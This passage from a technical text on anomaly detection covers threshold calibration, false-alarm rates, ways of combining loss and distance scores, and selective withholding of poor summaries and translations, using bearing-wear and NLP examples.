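In the wear tests, the normal test windows come from later in the bearing's life than the training windows. Some may already show slight wear, since Wang and colleagues dated its onset by a rule based on vibration strength. For bearing 3-5, training used the first 23 recordings and the rule put the onset at the 24th, so hardly any normal data remained for testing. A builder should still hold out data from later dates, other machines or other operating conditions, to match the conditions in which the detector will be used. A random split would overstate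 the detector's performance, because each of these windows shares half of its readings with the next and near-copies would end up in both the training and test sets.

On the axle-bearing data, the threshold on reconstruction error produced no false alarms but missed 93% of the faulty windows. On the same data, kNN distance in the embedding that Wang and colleagues trained separately had an AUROC of 99.96%. The two scores come from different networks, so this is not a clean comparison of loss and distance, but the difference in their results can't be seen from the false-alarm rate.

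The size of the held-out set limits how precisely the builder can control that rate. With 1,000 independent inputs and a target of 5%, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest of the 1,000 scores, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Unnoticed anomalies among the held-out inputs raise the threshold, so the detector misses more anomalies.

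Even an accurate threshold can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 normal inputs and 100 anomalies, and flags 5% of the normal inputs, or 500. If its FPR95 is 39%, which Hofmann and colleagues measured for kNN distance on their summariser, it accepts 39 anomalies and flags the other 61. Only 61 of the 561 alarms, or about one in nine, are then anomalies.

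If the staff can check only 100 alarms, the threshold has to rise until the detector flags less than 1% of normal inputs. FPR95 can't be used to predict how many anomalies the detector would still catch, because it describes performance at a single threshold.

Checking alarms gradually supplies labelled anomalies, but only of the kinds that the score already detects. To find other kinds, someone also has to check a random sample of accepted inputs. In this example, 39 of the 9,539 accepted inputs are anomalies, so finding one would take about 245 checks on average.

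### Adding two scores or taking the higher one

When loss and distance catch different anomalies, a builder may want to use both. They are on different scales, so each needs converting first. The builder can standardise each score on held-out normal data, as Chen and colleagues did when they combined a frozen and a fine-tuned network, or replace it with its percentile rank among the held-out scores. Ranks are safer when a score has a few enormous values, but every input above the highest held-out score gets the same rank of 100%, so ranks don't separate extreme anomalies from mild ones in that range.

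The builder can then add the two converted scores or take the higher one. For machines that record both continuous readings and on/off states, Wang and colleagues score each kind of data separately, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and take the higher one. Either way, the combined score needs its own threshold. If two independent scores each flag 5% of normal inputs, accepting an alarm from either one flags 9.75% of them.

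To see when each choice works best, suppose that the two scores are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and that both average 0 on normal inputs. The table gives the share of anomalies each choice catches when the threshold allows 5% false alarms.

| Average score of anomalies | First score alone | Sum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on the first, 0 on the second | 91% | 68% | 86% |
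| 1.5 on both | 44% | 68% | 54% |

Adding two scores works best when both respond a little to the same anomaly. When only one responds, the other adds only noise, which makes detection considerably worse. Taking the higher score does much less harm in that case, so it is the better choice when the two scores are meant to catch different kinds of anomaly. Adding does even more harm when one score ranks anomalies as more normal than normal inputs, as perplexity did on CNN articles.

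### Deciding when to withhold a summary

Ren and colleagues combined the two scores for a related purpose, which they call selective generation. The system has to predict which summaries or translations will be poor and withhold those, so it can still release a decent summary of an unfamiliar article.

They ranked outputs by perplexity and by relative Mahalanobis distance, with general web text as the background, and added the two percentile ranks. They had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources and used an automatic measure of quality for the translations. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and quality, with the sign chosen so that a higher correlation is better.

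| Score | Summaries: BBC only | Summaries: all sources | Translations: familiar text only | Translations: all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

With all sources mixed, the sum predicts quality better than perplexity alone for both tasks. For summaries, most of the gain comes from the distance, which reaches 0.385 by itself. For translations, the sum does better than either score alone, so the two complement each other.

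On BBC articles alone, the distance has almost no relation to quality, and adding it does not help. Using the distance between input embeddings instead lowers the correlation from 0.256 to 0.186, although 100 summaries are too few to measure the drop precisely. Here, one score is useful and the other is noisy, so a system that receives only familiar articles would do better with perplexity alone.

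Ren and colleagues also fitted a regression to a tenth of the data, using automatic quality scores as labels. The regression reached 0.422 on summaries from all sources, hardly better than the 0.415 from adding ranks, which needs no labels.

As the system withheld a growing share of the summaries, it withheld those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first. It kept nearly all the summaries of BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles until it was withholding about 30% of the total. For translations, choosing which to withhold by perplexity alone worked better than choosing by distance alone until the system was withholding about 65%, and worse beyond that.
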